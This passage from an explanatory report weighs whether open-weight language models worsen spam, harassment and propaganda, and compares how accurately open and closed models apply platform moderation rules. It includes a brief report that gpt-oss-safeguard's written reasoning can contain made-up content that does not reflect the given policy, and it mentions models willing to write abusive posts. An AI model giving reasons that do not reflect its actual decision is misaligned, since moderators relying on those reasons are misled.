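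Even if a model will write a post, people may not read it. Schroeder and colleagues concede that field experiments find modest changes in attitude, if any. They also describe the Russian campaign on Twitter around the 2016 US election, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers found no measurable effect on opinions or turnout. They blame human labour, blunt messages and slow revision, all of which language models would improve on. But if the campaign failed mainly because few people outside a small group saw its posts, cheaper writing wouldn't have helped much. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it.

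The same report finds little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread or more effective than human manipulation. It cites an estimate that only about 1% of the content social media users or platforms flag as misleading is AI-generated. When AI companies investigated influence operations, they found little sign that people shared the material widely. That finding may be weak evidence about open models, because a company can investigate its own service but has no records of what people do with downloaded weights.

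Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia describe a successful campaign in which AI agents spread false claims about heart medication for seven days, reached more than 85,000 people, and got 347 of them to repeat the claims. They don't explain who ran it, which models it used, or how the results were counted. The account reads more like a scenario than an experiment, and it shouldn't count as evidence that such campaigns work.

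The evidence is clearer for images than for text. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. None of the studies of text has a comparable finding, so evidence about which models people use to generate abusive text has to come from documented campaigns and exposed servers.

Poor results in political persuasion say little about harassment, however. A propagandist needs a large audience, but a harasser needs to reach only one person, and a reply or a direct message does that for free. More volume could also hurt a forum even if its filter works as well as before. Take the earlier made-up forum, with 1,000 posts a week, 50 of them bad, and a check that catches 80% of bad posts and wrongly flags 10% of acceptable ones. Now add 500 abusive posts written by a model, and suppose the check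 catches those at the same rate:

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Posts flagged for review | 135 | 535 |
| Bad posts left up | 10 | 110 |
| Precision | 30% | 82% |

Reviewers have four times as much work, and members see eleven times as much abuse. But precision improves because a larger share of what the check flags is abusive, so forum staff who watched only precision would think things were getting better.

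The 500 posts still need accounts, and open weights don't supply those. Suppose the abuser has 50 accounts that post ten times each. If the check missed posts independently, it would miss all ten from one account with probability 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. In practice the misses would cluster, since a style that fools the check once will probably fool it again, but moderators who ban accounts after a confirmed violation would still remove most of the 50 quickly. The accounts that last would mostly post acceptable things. To find those, moderators have to compare accounts with one another, as Marcus and colleagues and Olejnik recommend. That method doesn't depend on whether the text came from an open or a closed model.

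## The case that openness itself changes little

People who hold the third position think that for much of moderation, as for comparing accounts, it matters little whether a model is open or closed. They look at the marginal effect of published weights, which is what the weights add to what abusers and moderators could already do with closed models and older tools. They expect this effect to be small for both sides.

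Their main tool comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). Most of its 25 authors worked at universities and nonprofits, though some were at Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub, which have an interest in open models. The paper examines one earlier study of each of seven kinds of misuse, from phishing to synthetic child sexual abuse images. Six of the studies lacked some of the steps needed to show that open models had made the misuse worse.

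That finding shows only that evidence is missing, which is a weaker claim than that openness changes little. Kapoor and colleagues also assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for finding software vulnerabilities automatically, but considerable for sexual images altered without the subject's consent.

### Comment spam in six steps

The six-step framework is easy to try on comment spam, the advertising people post under articles and in forum threads, though Kapoor and colleagues don't apply it there.

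The first step is to specify the threat, who is behind it and what resources they have. Suppose a small marketing firm wants to post 10,000 comments linking to an online casino. It has a modest budget, cares only about clicks, and uses a language model to tailor each comment to its thread.

The second step is to estimate how bad the problem would be without open models. People were posting the same advertisement thousands of times before open models existed, which is why spam filters are among the oldest moderation tools. Today the firm could also use a closed model.

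The third step is to list the existing defences. A forum can limit how often new accounts post, hold their first links for review, block posts that name the casino, and ban accounts. The provider of a closed model can also ban the firm as a customer.

The fourth step, marginal risk, depends on what open models are compared with. Language models add some risk compared with older tools, because a filter that looks for repeated text will miss 10,000 differently worded comments. But a closed model adds the same risk. Its provider has little reason to refuse a request for a friendly comment with a link, because the request looks like ordinary marketing. Kapoor and colleagues raise a similar difficulty with vulnerability research, where a provider can't easily tell legitimate users from malicious ones.

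The remaining advantage of an open model is cost. Suppose a closed provider charges $4 to write all the comments, and each account manages ten comments before a moderator bans it. The firm then needs 1,000 accounts. With invented prices for those accounts, the sums are:

| | Accounts at 5 cents | Accounts at 0.1 cents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 accounts | $50 | $1 |
| Text from a closed model | $4 | $4 |
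| Total | $54 | $5 |
| Saving if the text were free | 7% | 80% |

On the forum where accounts cost 5 cents, free text lowers the cost of a comment from 0.54 cents to 0.50 cents. That would attract only spammers who expect to earn between those amounts per comment. Where accounts are almost free, the percentage saving is large, but a $5 bill would deter few spammers anyway. A downloaded model also needs hardware and electricity, so the real savings are smaller than these figures.

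Step five is to consider how easily defenders could adapt. The forum could hold every link from a new account, and an open model could help by checking whether comments are disguised advertisements. Step six is to state the assumptions, which here are mainly that the firm wants money and that the closed provider wouldn't notice what the firm was doing. If providers often caught spammers, open weights would matter more.

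On these assumptions, open weights add little to comment spam. The answer at step four is different for harassment because some closed models refuse to write it, as Claude and GPT-5 refused to write hate speech in the NATO centre's tests. Other closed models are less strict, so a harasser can probably find one that will help with some abuse, but an open model makes the worst abuse easier to produce.

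### Accounts, reach and money

Those who think openness matters little usually say writing was never the hard part of abuse. Kapoor and colleagues, reviewing a 2023 study of propaganda production costs, argue that the cost of distributing propaganda is "likely to overshadow" the cost of writing it. Propagandists have to maintain profiles and evade platforms' checks on account behavior. Kapoor and colleagues offer no figures, but their argument fits the small audience the 2016 Russian campaign found on Twitter.

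The argument from reach is strongest for propaganda, because a new account has few followers and its posts go mostly unread. It is weaker for comments under popular articles, which can reach the articles' readers, and for harassment, which needs to reach only its target.

Cost limits spammers more than anyone else, because a spam campaign that costs more than it earns will stop. Governments that run influence operations don't need a profit, and neither does someone with a grudge. The need for accounts is a more general limit, since spammers, propagandists and persistent harassers all lose accounts to bans. This limit is weakest where anyone can register again in a minute, as on many small forums.

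### The same test for the benefits

Supporters of open weights often apply the marginal test to harms and then count the benefits in full. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework gives no way to weigh marginal benefits against marginal risks. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, defined both in the same terms in its report to the president. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) counts a risk or benefit as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

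1. It is greater with open weights than with closed models.
2. It is greater than with non-AI technology or with models too small to meet the report's definition.
3. It comes from future releases, over and above the weights already public.

Much of the case for open moderation models doesn't clearly meet the first condition. OpenAI's Moderation API is free and doesn't require a forum to have its own hardware, so a forum that wants ordinary harassment flagged would gain little by running a model itself. If it wants to apply its own rules, it can give them to a general closed model, although that usually costs money.

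Open weights still have some advantages over closed models. A forum can keep private messages on its own machines, a researcher can rerun exactly the same model years later, and neither has to worry that the maker will withdraw the model. But most forums don't scan private messages or publish research, so for them the added benefit is mainly protection against a shutdown like Perspective's.

The third condition weakens both sides' arguments about new releases. Ruiz and colleagues found that a Qwen model with only 2 billion parameters would write almost any political post they asked for, and nobody can withdraw that model. So the next open model adds little for someone who wants short, nasty posts. Likewise, a new open classifier helps moderators only as far as it improves on CoPE or gpt-oss-safeguard.

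The claim that openness changes little can mean that the next open-weight release will change little, which is fairly convincing for short text. It can also mean that publishing weights has made little difference since it began. That is much harder to establish, because it requires guessing what closed providers would have allowed if abusers had had no open models to use instead.

### Staff, review time and the will to enforce

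Holders of this view argue that moderators face shortages no model can fix. In the hypothetical forum described earlier, a volunteer who spends three minutes on each of the 135 weekly flags works almost seven hours a week. A better check that wrongly flagged half as many acceptable posts would cut that to about four and a half hours.

A more accurate model therefore does help with a shortage of staff, so staffing is not all that matters. But a closed model with the same accuracy would save the same hours. With either kind of model, people still have to read the remaining posts, answer appeals and decide the rules.

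Some platforms have moderation tools and choose not to use them. Meta develops its own models and has published several, yet in 2025 it decided to raise the confidence its filters need before removing posts. NTIA says political deepfakes are hard to remove partly because social media platforms are reluctant to take them down. Free models can't change such decisions. Volunteer forums probably lack time more often than willingness, so they have more to gain than Meta does from better moderation tools, whoever makes them.

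### What NTIA concluded, and what came next

NTIA received 332 public comments on open weights and concluded in July 2024 that the evidence didn't show that restrictions were warranted, but didn't rule out a future need for them. It recommended that the government collect evidence, watch for warning signs and be ready to act. It was more worried about images than text. It found that open models had already increased the risk from synthetic child sexual abuse material, which could overwhelm platforms' safety teams. On disinformation, it called assessments "mixed" and said a key question was whether volume alone could overwhelm the people who keep it off platforms.

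The report is also a poor guide to moderation because it covers only models with at least 10 billion parameters and treats smaller ones as part of the baseline. Many of the models that matter to forums and their abusers are smaller than that. CoPE has 9 billion parameters, and none of the 21 models in the main *TamperBench* study has more than 8 billion.

US policy has since concentrated on hacking and competition with China. In August 2026, the White House planned to exempt open models from its voluntary review of advanced AI, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Eight days later, PYMNTS reported in *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) that the administration was preparing to include powerful open models in its cybersecurity tests. The administration had still not published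 the framework by mid-October, and Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell, among other things, which models it covered.

Washington has also "debated a ban and declined it", according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes limits on government purchases of Chinese models instead. None of this was aimed at spam or harassment, so the absence of a ban isn't evidence that officials considered those harms small.

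### Small effects can add up

One objection is that a tiny effect per message can still be large in total. If a platform receives a million spam comments a day and removes 98% of them, 20,000 stay up. If open weights lowered the removal rate to 97%, 30,000 would stay up, and users would see 50% more spam.

This is a good reason not to dismiss small effects, but it doesn't show that open weights have one. Showing that would require comparing the spam that gets through with the spam that closed models would have produced anyway. Small benefits multiply in the same way. If open models saved an hour a week at each of 10,000 forums, volunteers would save 10,000 hours a week in total, though nobody would notice much at any one forum.

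### How far behind open models are

The marginal effect also depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. NTIA recommended tracking this lag, and several groups now do.

| Measure | How far open models trail |
| --- | --- |
| General capability, December 3, 2026 | 93 days |
| General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
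| Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest figure. It takes the score of the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and finds the day a publicly available closed model first reached it. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Laboratories may have reached those scores earlier with unreleased models, so the real gap may be longer.

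The four-month average is from the research group Epoch AI. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* is the source of the cybersecurity figure. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found the larger gap on those whose questions aren't public. Developers can't train on questions they haven't seen, so the private results probably better reflect how models perform on new tasks.

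In 2024, organisations that wrote to the US government estimated that open models were about six months to a year and a half behind closed ones, according to NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. Today's general estimates are shorter, but the gap hasn't closed steadily. By Raschka's method, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when Meta released it in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 at its release this November.

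A gap of three or even ten months between closed and open models hardly matters for spam and insults, because much older and smaller models already write them well enough. It matters more for the swarms that Schroeder and colleagues fear, whose personas would have to remember, plan and adapt for weeks. If a closed model could run such swarms convincingly, platforms might have only a few months to prepare before anyone could run them on an open model without a provider watching.

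### When closed services change

Publishing weights adds little abuse if closed providers already let a lot through. As those providers get better at refusing requests and banning users, abusers have more reason to switch to open models, and the marginal harm of open weights grows even if the open models stay the same. A finding that openness made little difference in 2024 can therefore become outdated without any new release. Zhou describes Anthropic tightening its controls in October 2026, but those measures were meant to stop competitors from copying its models and probably do little against spammers.

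Closed services can also become less dependable for moderators. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A platform using either model to judge posts would have lost it without the months of notice that Perspective's users received.

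## How accurately open-weight models apply a platform's rules

A platform that lost its closed model this way could probably switch to an open one without making more mistakes, at least for short English posts and simple rules. The best independent evidence comes from researchers at Duke University, who found that three open models judged Bluesky posts about as accurately as four closed ones. Companies that make moderation models report similar results, but on tests they designed themselves. Both open and closed models still have difficulty judging harassment, and rewording a rule can change the verdict on a borderline post.

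### Three ways to build the check

Suppose a cycling forum bans the sale of used helmets because buyers can't tell whether a helmet has been in a crash. If one member offers an old helmet for free and another asks £20 for theirs, only the second post breaks the rule.

Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma check text against fixed categories of harm, such as hate speech and sexual content. Neither has a category for helmets, so both posts would pass. Llama Guard also names the category a post falls into, while ShieldGemma gives only a yes or no. Chakrabarti and colleagues point out that these models are meant for checking chatbot prompts and responses, so they may suit forum posts less well.

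OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard receives the forum's rule with each post and writes out its reasoning before it answers. For the free helmet, it might reason that the rule covers sales, that a gift isn't a sale, and that the post is therefore allowed. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner, the in-house tool behind gpt-oss-safeguard, by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. According to OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), a forum can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high. This design is slow mainly because the model has to run again for every word of reasoning.

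Zentropi's CoPE also receives the rule, but it answers in a single pass. Its prompt asks for a 1 if the post meets the policy's criteria and a 0 if it doesn't, so the model needs to generate only one character. Because a language model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text, the probability of a 1 can serve as a score, which the forum compares with a threshold. CoPE gives no reasons for its answer. Musubi's PolicyLM-1.7B has the same design but is much smaller.

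Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) describes a newer version that can answer several questions in one pass, so the forum could ask about hate speech, threats and used helmets together. When a prompt contains several questions, a yes on harassment can make a yes on hate speech more likely, whatever the post says. Asking each question separately avoids this problem but multiplies the computing required. Zentropi trained CoPE-B-S1 to keep its answers independent, and suggests asking a question again separately when the answer is doubtful and could lead to serious action. The software that runs the model also processes the rulebook once and reuses the result for every post, which saves a lot of computing when the rulebook is several pages long and the post is one line.

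ROOST considers Zentropi's single-pass models useful at a different stage of moderation from slower reasoning models. For instance, a platform might run CoPE on every post and gpt-oss-safeguard only on the doubtful ones. But a forum that uses an open-weight model may not run it itself. ROOST's *Zentropi CoPE*, a documentation page for Coop, lists a Zentropi account as a requirement for Coop's built-in connection to CoPE. A forum that uses this connection depends on a hosted service, as Perspective's users did.

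### Teaching a model to follow the written rule

A model given a platform's rules can appear to apply them when it is only flagging what most people find offensive. On a forum that bans slurs, its decisions will look correct. The problem shows up only where the rules differ from common opinion, such as on a linguistics forum that allows members to discuss slurs.

Chakrabarti and colleagues designed CoPE's training to make this shortcut fail. They paired the same posts with contradictory policies, so that the correct answer depended on the policy. For example, a post that repeats an insulting stereotype breaks a broad policy against hate speech but not a narrow one that bans only violent threats. A model that judges the post by its general offensiveness will get one of the two wrong.

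The training covered seven kinds of content: hate speech, sexual content, violent threats, harassment, self-harm, drug sales and toxicity (rudeness towards other people in the conversation). For each, the team wrote a moderate policy and four others that ranged from very permissive to very strict. For some kinds of content, they also made three to five small changes to each policy, such as removing one group from the list of protected groups, which produced roughly 15 to 25 versions for each of those kinds.

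This works only if the policies are clear enough that people applying them separately reach the same answer. The team found unclear passages by rewording each policy and looking for labels that changed, a technique they call binocular labeling:

1. They drafted a policy and had Claude 3 Opus, a closed model, reword it without changing its meaning. They tidied the new version by hand.
2. SafetyKit, a moderation tool that runs on GPT-4, labeled the same posts under each version.
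3. People read only the posts whose labels differed, and chose the label that fitted the policy better.
4. The team rewrote the policy to clear up whatever had caused the differences, then repeated the process until each version flagged roughly 90% of the posts that the other did.

With this method, people didn't have to label most of the posts. But if both versions led SafetyKit to the same wrong label, nobody would have seen the error, so CoPE may have learned some of GPT-4's misreadings as correct answers.

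The team trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on these examples and left the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 itself unchanged. They excluded rules that depend on outside facts or an author's intentions, so CoPE wasn't trained on rules against misinformation or against bad-faith replies like the ones Bluesky hides. They also trained and tested it only in English.

### CoPE's scores

Tests of moderation models often report an F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity:

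F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity)

The made-up forum's first check caught 80% of bad posts with 30% precision, giving an F1 of 43%. With the higher threshold, both figures are about 60%, and so is F1. F1 also depends on the share of test posts that are bad. If half of them were bad instead of 5%, the same first check would have an F1 of 84%. F1 scores are therefore safe to compare only when they come from the same test.

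Chakrabarti and colleagues tested CoPE on posts and policy versions that they had kept out of its training. They compared it with the closed GPT-4o and two fixed-category classifiers, which they left out where a kind of content was outside the classifier's categories:

| F1 score | CoPE | GPT-4o | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hate speech, own test | 91% | 87% | 74% | 80% |
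| Hate speech, public Ethos dataset | 84% | 84% | 83% | 82% |
| Toxicity | 90% | 75% | – | – |
| Sexual content | 89% | 82% | 60% | 85% |
| Self-harm | 88% | 88% | 73% | 78% |
| Harassment | 73% | 30% | – | 52% |

The benchmark comes from a vendor, Zentropi, where both lead authors work. Apart from the outside datasets for hate speech and toxicity, the team made the test in much the same way as the training data, which probably helps CoPE. On Ethos, whose definition of hate speech differs from those in the training data, CoPE's lead over GPT-4o disappeared, and the two fixed-category classifiers came within two points. A platform with a common definition of hate speech may do nearly as well with a fixed-category classifier, so policy-reading models seem most useful to platforms with less common rules.

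CoPE's lead on harassment is large, but it wrongly flagged more posts than GPT-4o. Out of every 100 harassing posts, GPT-4o caught only 17, but every post it flagged was harassing. CoPE caught 78 but would also have flagged about 35 acceptable posts. A forum that removes posts automatically might prefer GPT-4o, while one with volunteers to check the flags would probably choose CoPE. Chakrabarti and colleagues don't know whether their harassment data was inconsistent or harassment is just harder to judge.

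The paper gives no scores for violent threats or drug sales, though the team says it tested all seven kinds of content. In Zentropi's later benchmark, described below, this version of CoPE scored 76% on violence and 68% on drugs, among its lowest scores.

### The Duke test on Bluesky posts

Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, compared the models with a real social network's moderators, using posts from that network. Unlike Zentropi, they don't sell a moderation model.

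In August 2025 the researchers collected about 1.6 billion Bluesky posts from 25 million accounts and drew a random 4% of the accounts. They kept only English posts that weren't replies and contained no images, links or mentions of other users, which left 4.3 million. Bluesky publishes its moderators' labels, and the researchers chose "rude", "intolerant" and "threat". The 4.3 million posts carried only 261 of these labels, so the researchers searched the full collection until they had at least 520 posts for each label, and added a random set of posts with no label.

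Chou and colleagues measured how long after each post its label appeared, to find out whether people or software had applied the labels. More than 80% of the labels appeared at least a day after the post, which they considered too slow and irregular for an automated system. This evidence is indirect, but it agrees with Bluesky's statement that its moderators apply the "rude" label manually.

Two of the researchers also labeled 520 of the "rude" posts and 786 unlabeled ones without consulting each other. Each pair among the two researchers and Bluesky's moderators agreed on 83% to 92% of these posts. The models agreed with Bluesky's moderators on 84% to 91%, so they differed from the moderators on rudeness about as much as people did.

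The three open models were OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B and a version of Alibaba's Qwen3, all of which produce reasoning before they answer. Each fits on one consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, though the team ran gpt-oss-20b through Amazon's hosting service. The paper's description of its models lists a Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters, but one of its tables lists a 4-billion version, so it isn't clear which one the team ran. The closed models were GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. None of the seven was trained for this task. Each received the post, Bluesky's one-line description of the label, and an instruction to answer yes or no.

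On posts where the human judges agreed, the open models had a sensitivity of 81% to 97%, and the closed ones 72% to 98%. Specificity was 91% to 100% for the open models and 93% to 99% for the closed ones. No model was the most accurate on all three labels. Leaving out the posts the judges disagreed about makes every model look better, because those posts are probably also the hardest to judge.

Accuracy depended more on the label being applied than on whether the model was open. For rudeness, the models caught 95% to 98% of rude posts and left alone 91% to 96% of acceptable ones. The paper's abstract has this the wrong way round. For intolerance and threats, the models left alone 98% to 100% of acceptable posts, but most missed a much larger share of the bad ones than they did for rudeness. The exceptions were two OpenAI models, GPT-5, which is closed, and gpt-oss-20b, which is open.

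Bluesky's label descriptions may explain part of this. Bluesky describes rudeness in a full sentence that mentions crude language and disrespectful comments, but intolerance only as "Discrimination against protected groups", with no list of groups. Chou and colleagues call for clearer definitions and for examples. They tried only one prompt for each label, so they couldn't measure how much a better definition would help.

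The same test also shows how often a closed service might refuse to process a post that a moderator needs judged. Microsoft's Azure, which hosted three of the closed models, blocked 130 to 138 posts per model in each of the rudeness and intolerance tests. In the threat test it blocked 255 posts for GPT-5, 279 for Grok 4 and 324 for GPT-4o. Google blocked one post in total for Gemini. The counts for the three Azure models are so similar on rudeness and intolerance that Azure's own filter probably caused most of those blocks. A moderator's risk of having posts blocked therefore depends a great deal on which company hosts the model.

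When Azure's filter blocked a post, Chou and colleagues counted it as a yes from the model because they reasoned that the filter targeted the same kind of harm. If the post really was a threat, this raises the closed model's measured sensitivity, even though the model may never have processed the post. A forum could adopt the same rule, but it would then wrongly flag any posts it allows that Azure's filter blocks.

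The team was also generous to the open models. It cut off any answer that ran past 10,000 tokens (pieces of words) and left those posts out of the scores. This excluded 43 posts for gpt-oss-20b in the rudeness test and 17 in the other two tests combined, plus one post for each of the other open models. A forum using these models would still have to decide what to do with such posts.

### Older results and what is still missing

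The Duke result is a large change from a few years ago. Chou and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Kumar and colleagues gave five language models 5,000 toxic and 5,000 acceptable comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. The closed models classified 70% to 73% of the comments correctly. Llama 2, the only open model, classified 63% correctly, with a precision of 59%. Random guessing would have scored 50%, so Kumar and colleagues concluded that Llama 2 couldn't do the task.

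Some of the improvement since then may come from easier posts, because the closed models also scored much higher on Bluesky than their predecessors had on the older comments. The gap between open and closed models is a better measure of progress, because both judged the same posts in each study. Llama 2 trailed the closed models by 7 to 10 points, while the open models in the Duke test matched the closed ones and sometimes did better.

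Tuning could help more on rules that are specific to one community. According to Chou and colleagues, Zhan and colleagues tuned open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters on comments from 15 Reddit communities, using 8,000 moderator decisions from each community. The tuned models were right on 72.5% to 78% of new comments and beat GPT-4o and two other larger models by 11.5 points on average. These scores are still well below those for Bluesky's three labels. Communities have many rules, and moderators sometimes remove comments for reasons the text doesn't reveal.

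AlDahoul, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Guardians of digital safety*, tested Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's moderation model and several general models on posts from X, Amazon reviews and news articles. They too found that language models were accurate and produced few false positives or false negatives.

The Duke study excluded replies, which is its biggest weakness for a forum. Many insults on forums come in replies, and a reply like "of course *you* would say that" is hard to judge without the post above it. The study covered only 3,306 posts, and every model in it dates from 2025 or earlier. Rule-breaking posts were also far more common in the test than on Bluesky, so a forum shouldn't expect the same precision on its own posts.

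### How gpt-oss-safeguard scored

OpenAI compared gpt-oss-safeguard with the general gpt-oss models it came from, with the closed GPT-5, and with Safety Reasoner. In an internal test, each model received several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if the model got every policy right. A second test used posts OpenAI had released in 2022, and a third used ToxicChat, a public collection of messages people sent to a chatbot.

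| Model | All policies right | 2022 posts, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (in-house) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The scores below 50% come from a strict test, which counts a post as correct only if the model judges every policy correctly. If a model judged each of ten policies correctly 93% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all ten right on only 48% of posts. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies it used, so the accuracy on a single policy could be quite different from 93%.

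The extra training added 11 to 14 points on this strict test and between 2.5 and about 4 on the other two. The smaller safeguard model did almost as well as the larger one, and slightly better on ToxicChat, which helps forums with modest hardware. Both models scored higher than GPT-5 on two tests and slightly lower on the third.

The benchmark also comes from the model's vendor, OpenAI, which used its own policies on the internal test and the 2022 posts, and a short prompt adapted from those policies for ToxicChat. None of the tests measures how well the model follows a policy that a forum's volunteers wrote quickly.

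The report repeats the two limits OpenAI gave at launch, on accuracy and running costs. It also warns that the written reasoning can contain made-up content, including text that doesn't reflect the policy in the prompt. A moderator who reads the reasoning to learn why a post was flagged may therefore find a rule that the forum doesn't have.

### Rankings from companies with a model to sell

Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B*, the documentation for a successor to CoPE that the company published in May 2026, ranks 18 models on Zentropi's own policies. The average covers seven kinds of content, including the two in the last columns:

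| Model | Weights | Average F1 | Harassment | Toxicity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoPE-B-A4B | Open | 81% | 72% | 80% |
| CoPE, the 2025 version | Open | 80% | 71% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 78% | 74% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Closed | 78% | 75% | 70% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Open | 76% | 65% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 75% | 61% | 63% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Open | 75% | 68% | 62% |
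| ShieldGemma | Open | 58% | 42% | 60% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Open | 52% | 32% | 43% |

CoPE-B-A4B has a slightly higher average than GPT-5.4, but only because of the toxicity column. Zentropi's definition of toxicity is unusual, and GPT-5.4 caught every toxic post but also flagged many posts that Zentropi considers acceptable. Without toxicity, both models average 81%. Open and closed models are therefore roughly equal on most of Zentropi's policies, but CoPE follows the unusual definition more closely. For a forum with unusual rules, that could matter more than the average.

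The fixed-category classifiers did badly partly because Zentropi tested them against policies they weren't built to follow. ShieldGemma caught only 5% of violent posts, but it scored respectably on Ethos, where the definition was closer to its own.

Some of these figures also rest on very few posts. Every sensitivity score in Zentropi's violence test fits a whole number of posts out of 39, which suggests the test had only about 39 violent posts. If so, one post would move a model's sensitivity by 2.6 points, and small gaps in the violence ranking would mean little. Zentropi had also relabeled its test posts. The 2025 version of CoPE scored 81% on the relabeled hate speech test, compared with 91% in the paper, although the model hadn't changed.

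One model, Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B-MM*, scored slightly higher than CoPE-B-A4B, with an average of 82%. This version also accepts images, but using it requires a commercial licence. The text-only version is free to use and alter.

Zentropi has since created a measure it calls policy steerability, meant to show how well a model applies different policies to the same posts instead of defaulting to a built-in definition of harm. Zentropi's *Our Birthday Present to the Trust & Safety Community* (2026) gives GPT-5.4 the highest score, 0.777, followed by the open CoPE-B-S1 at 0.766 and OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120b at 0.724. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.516 and Llama Guard 4 scored 0.045. CoPE-B-A4B had scored 0.634.

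Willner argues that general models classify posts in line with their own safety training. Claude Opus 4.6's scores fit that argument, since its steerability was much lower than its ordinary accuracy would suggest, but GPT-5.4 doesn't fit it, because it came first on a test that Willner's own company designed. Some closed general models can evidently follow a platform's policy at least as well as a specialized open one, so a platform would need another reason to choose the open one, such as being able to keep its own copy.

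In October 2026, the software company Red Hat published *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026), which compared Jev, a closed decision model, with Red Hat's guardrails on safety performance, cost and speed. Like Zentropi, Red Hat was testing its own product. The guardrails are meant for companies' AI applications, so the comparison is less relevant to a forum than Chou and colleagues' study of real posts.

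A forum also can't use a ranking to choose its threshold. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Saha, 2026) reports that people often leave a decision model's threshold at the default of 0.50 without checking whether it suits their task. Zentropi warns that CoPE-B-A4B gives more extreme scores than the earlier CoPE, so a forum that had set its threshold at 0.8 for the old model would have to test the new one on its own posts before switching.

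### Verdicts that flip

Even a model with a high F1 score may give different verdicts on the same joke posted by two people. Chakrabarti and colleagues cite Palla and colleagues (2025), who argue that language models are inconsistent because they are sensitive to minor changes in a prompt's phrasing. A moderator who changes "Don't insult other members" to "Personal insults are not allowed" wouldn't expect the verdicts to change, but some borderline posts might now stay up and others come down.

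CoPE's training gives a rough idea of how much wording can matter. The team kept rewriting each policy until the posts flagged by the original and reworded versions matched with an F1 above 90%. At exactly 90%, two versions that each flagged 100 posts would have 90 in common, and another 20 posts would be flagged under only one wording. Specialists had revised these policies several times to remove ambiguity, so results under a forum's ordinary rules would probably change more with rewording.

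The other cause is chance during training. A developer usually randomizes some settings, such as the order in which the model sees its examples, and different random settings produce slightly different models. Gomez and colleagues (2024) found that moderation classifiers with similar accuracy can disagree about the same post because of small choices like these.

Suppose a developer trains a classifier twice, changing only the random seed, and each version classifies 900 of 1,000 posts correctly. If the versions share 60 of their 100 mistakes, each makes 40 that the other avoids, so they disagree about 80 posts. The developer publishes one version, perhaps without looking at the other. Its accuracy is 90% either way, but the verdicts on those 80 posts depend on the random seed.

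Open weights let a forum keep such a verdict from changing, though they don't make it any less arbitrary. A forum that runs its own copy can control the settings that introduce randomness into the answers. Chou and colleagues tried to do this for all seven models, but Azure didn't let them set one of the controls and Google didn't support another. The forum also decides when to update its copy, whereas Jigsaw's retraining of Perspective changed thousands of verdicts without notice. But if many forums use the same classifier, open or closed, someone whose style of joking it misclassifies will get the same wrong verdict on all of them.

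A forum can look for verdicts that change with a rule's wording by writing the rule in two ways, having the model apply both versions to a few hundred old posts, and reading the posts where the answers differ. This works with closed models too. In some cases the model will be wrong. In others, the moderators will probably find that they disagree about the post themselves and need to decide what the rule means before any model can apply it.

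## Who gets wrongly flagged or left unprotected

A model may misjudge some groups' posts much more often than others'. Moderators who disagree about a rule can discuss it, but the people whose posts the model misjudges usually have no part in that discussion.

Suppose two groups each write 10,000 harmless posts, and a platform's classifier wrongly flags 500 from the first group and 1,000 from the second. The false positive rates are 5% and 10%, so the false positive gap is 5 percentage points. A platform that published only its overall rate would report 7.5%. If the second group were a minority that wrote a tenth of the harmless posts, the overall rate would be 5.5%, and the gap would be almost impossible to see from that figure.

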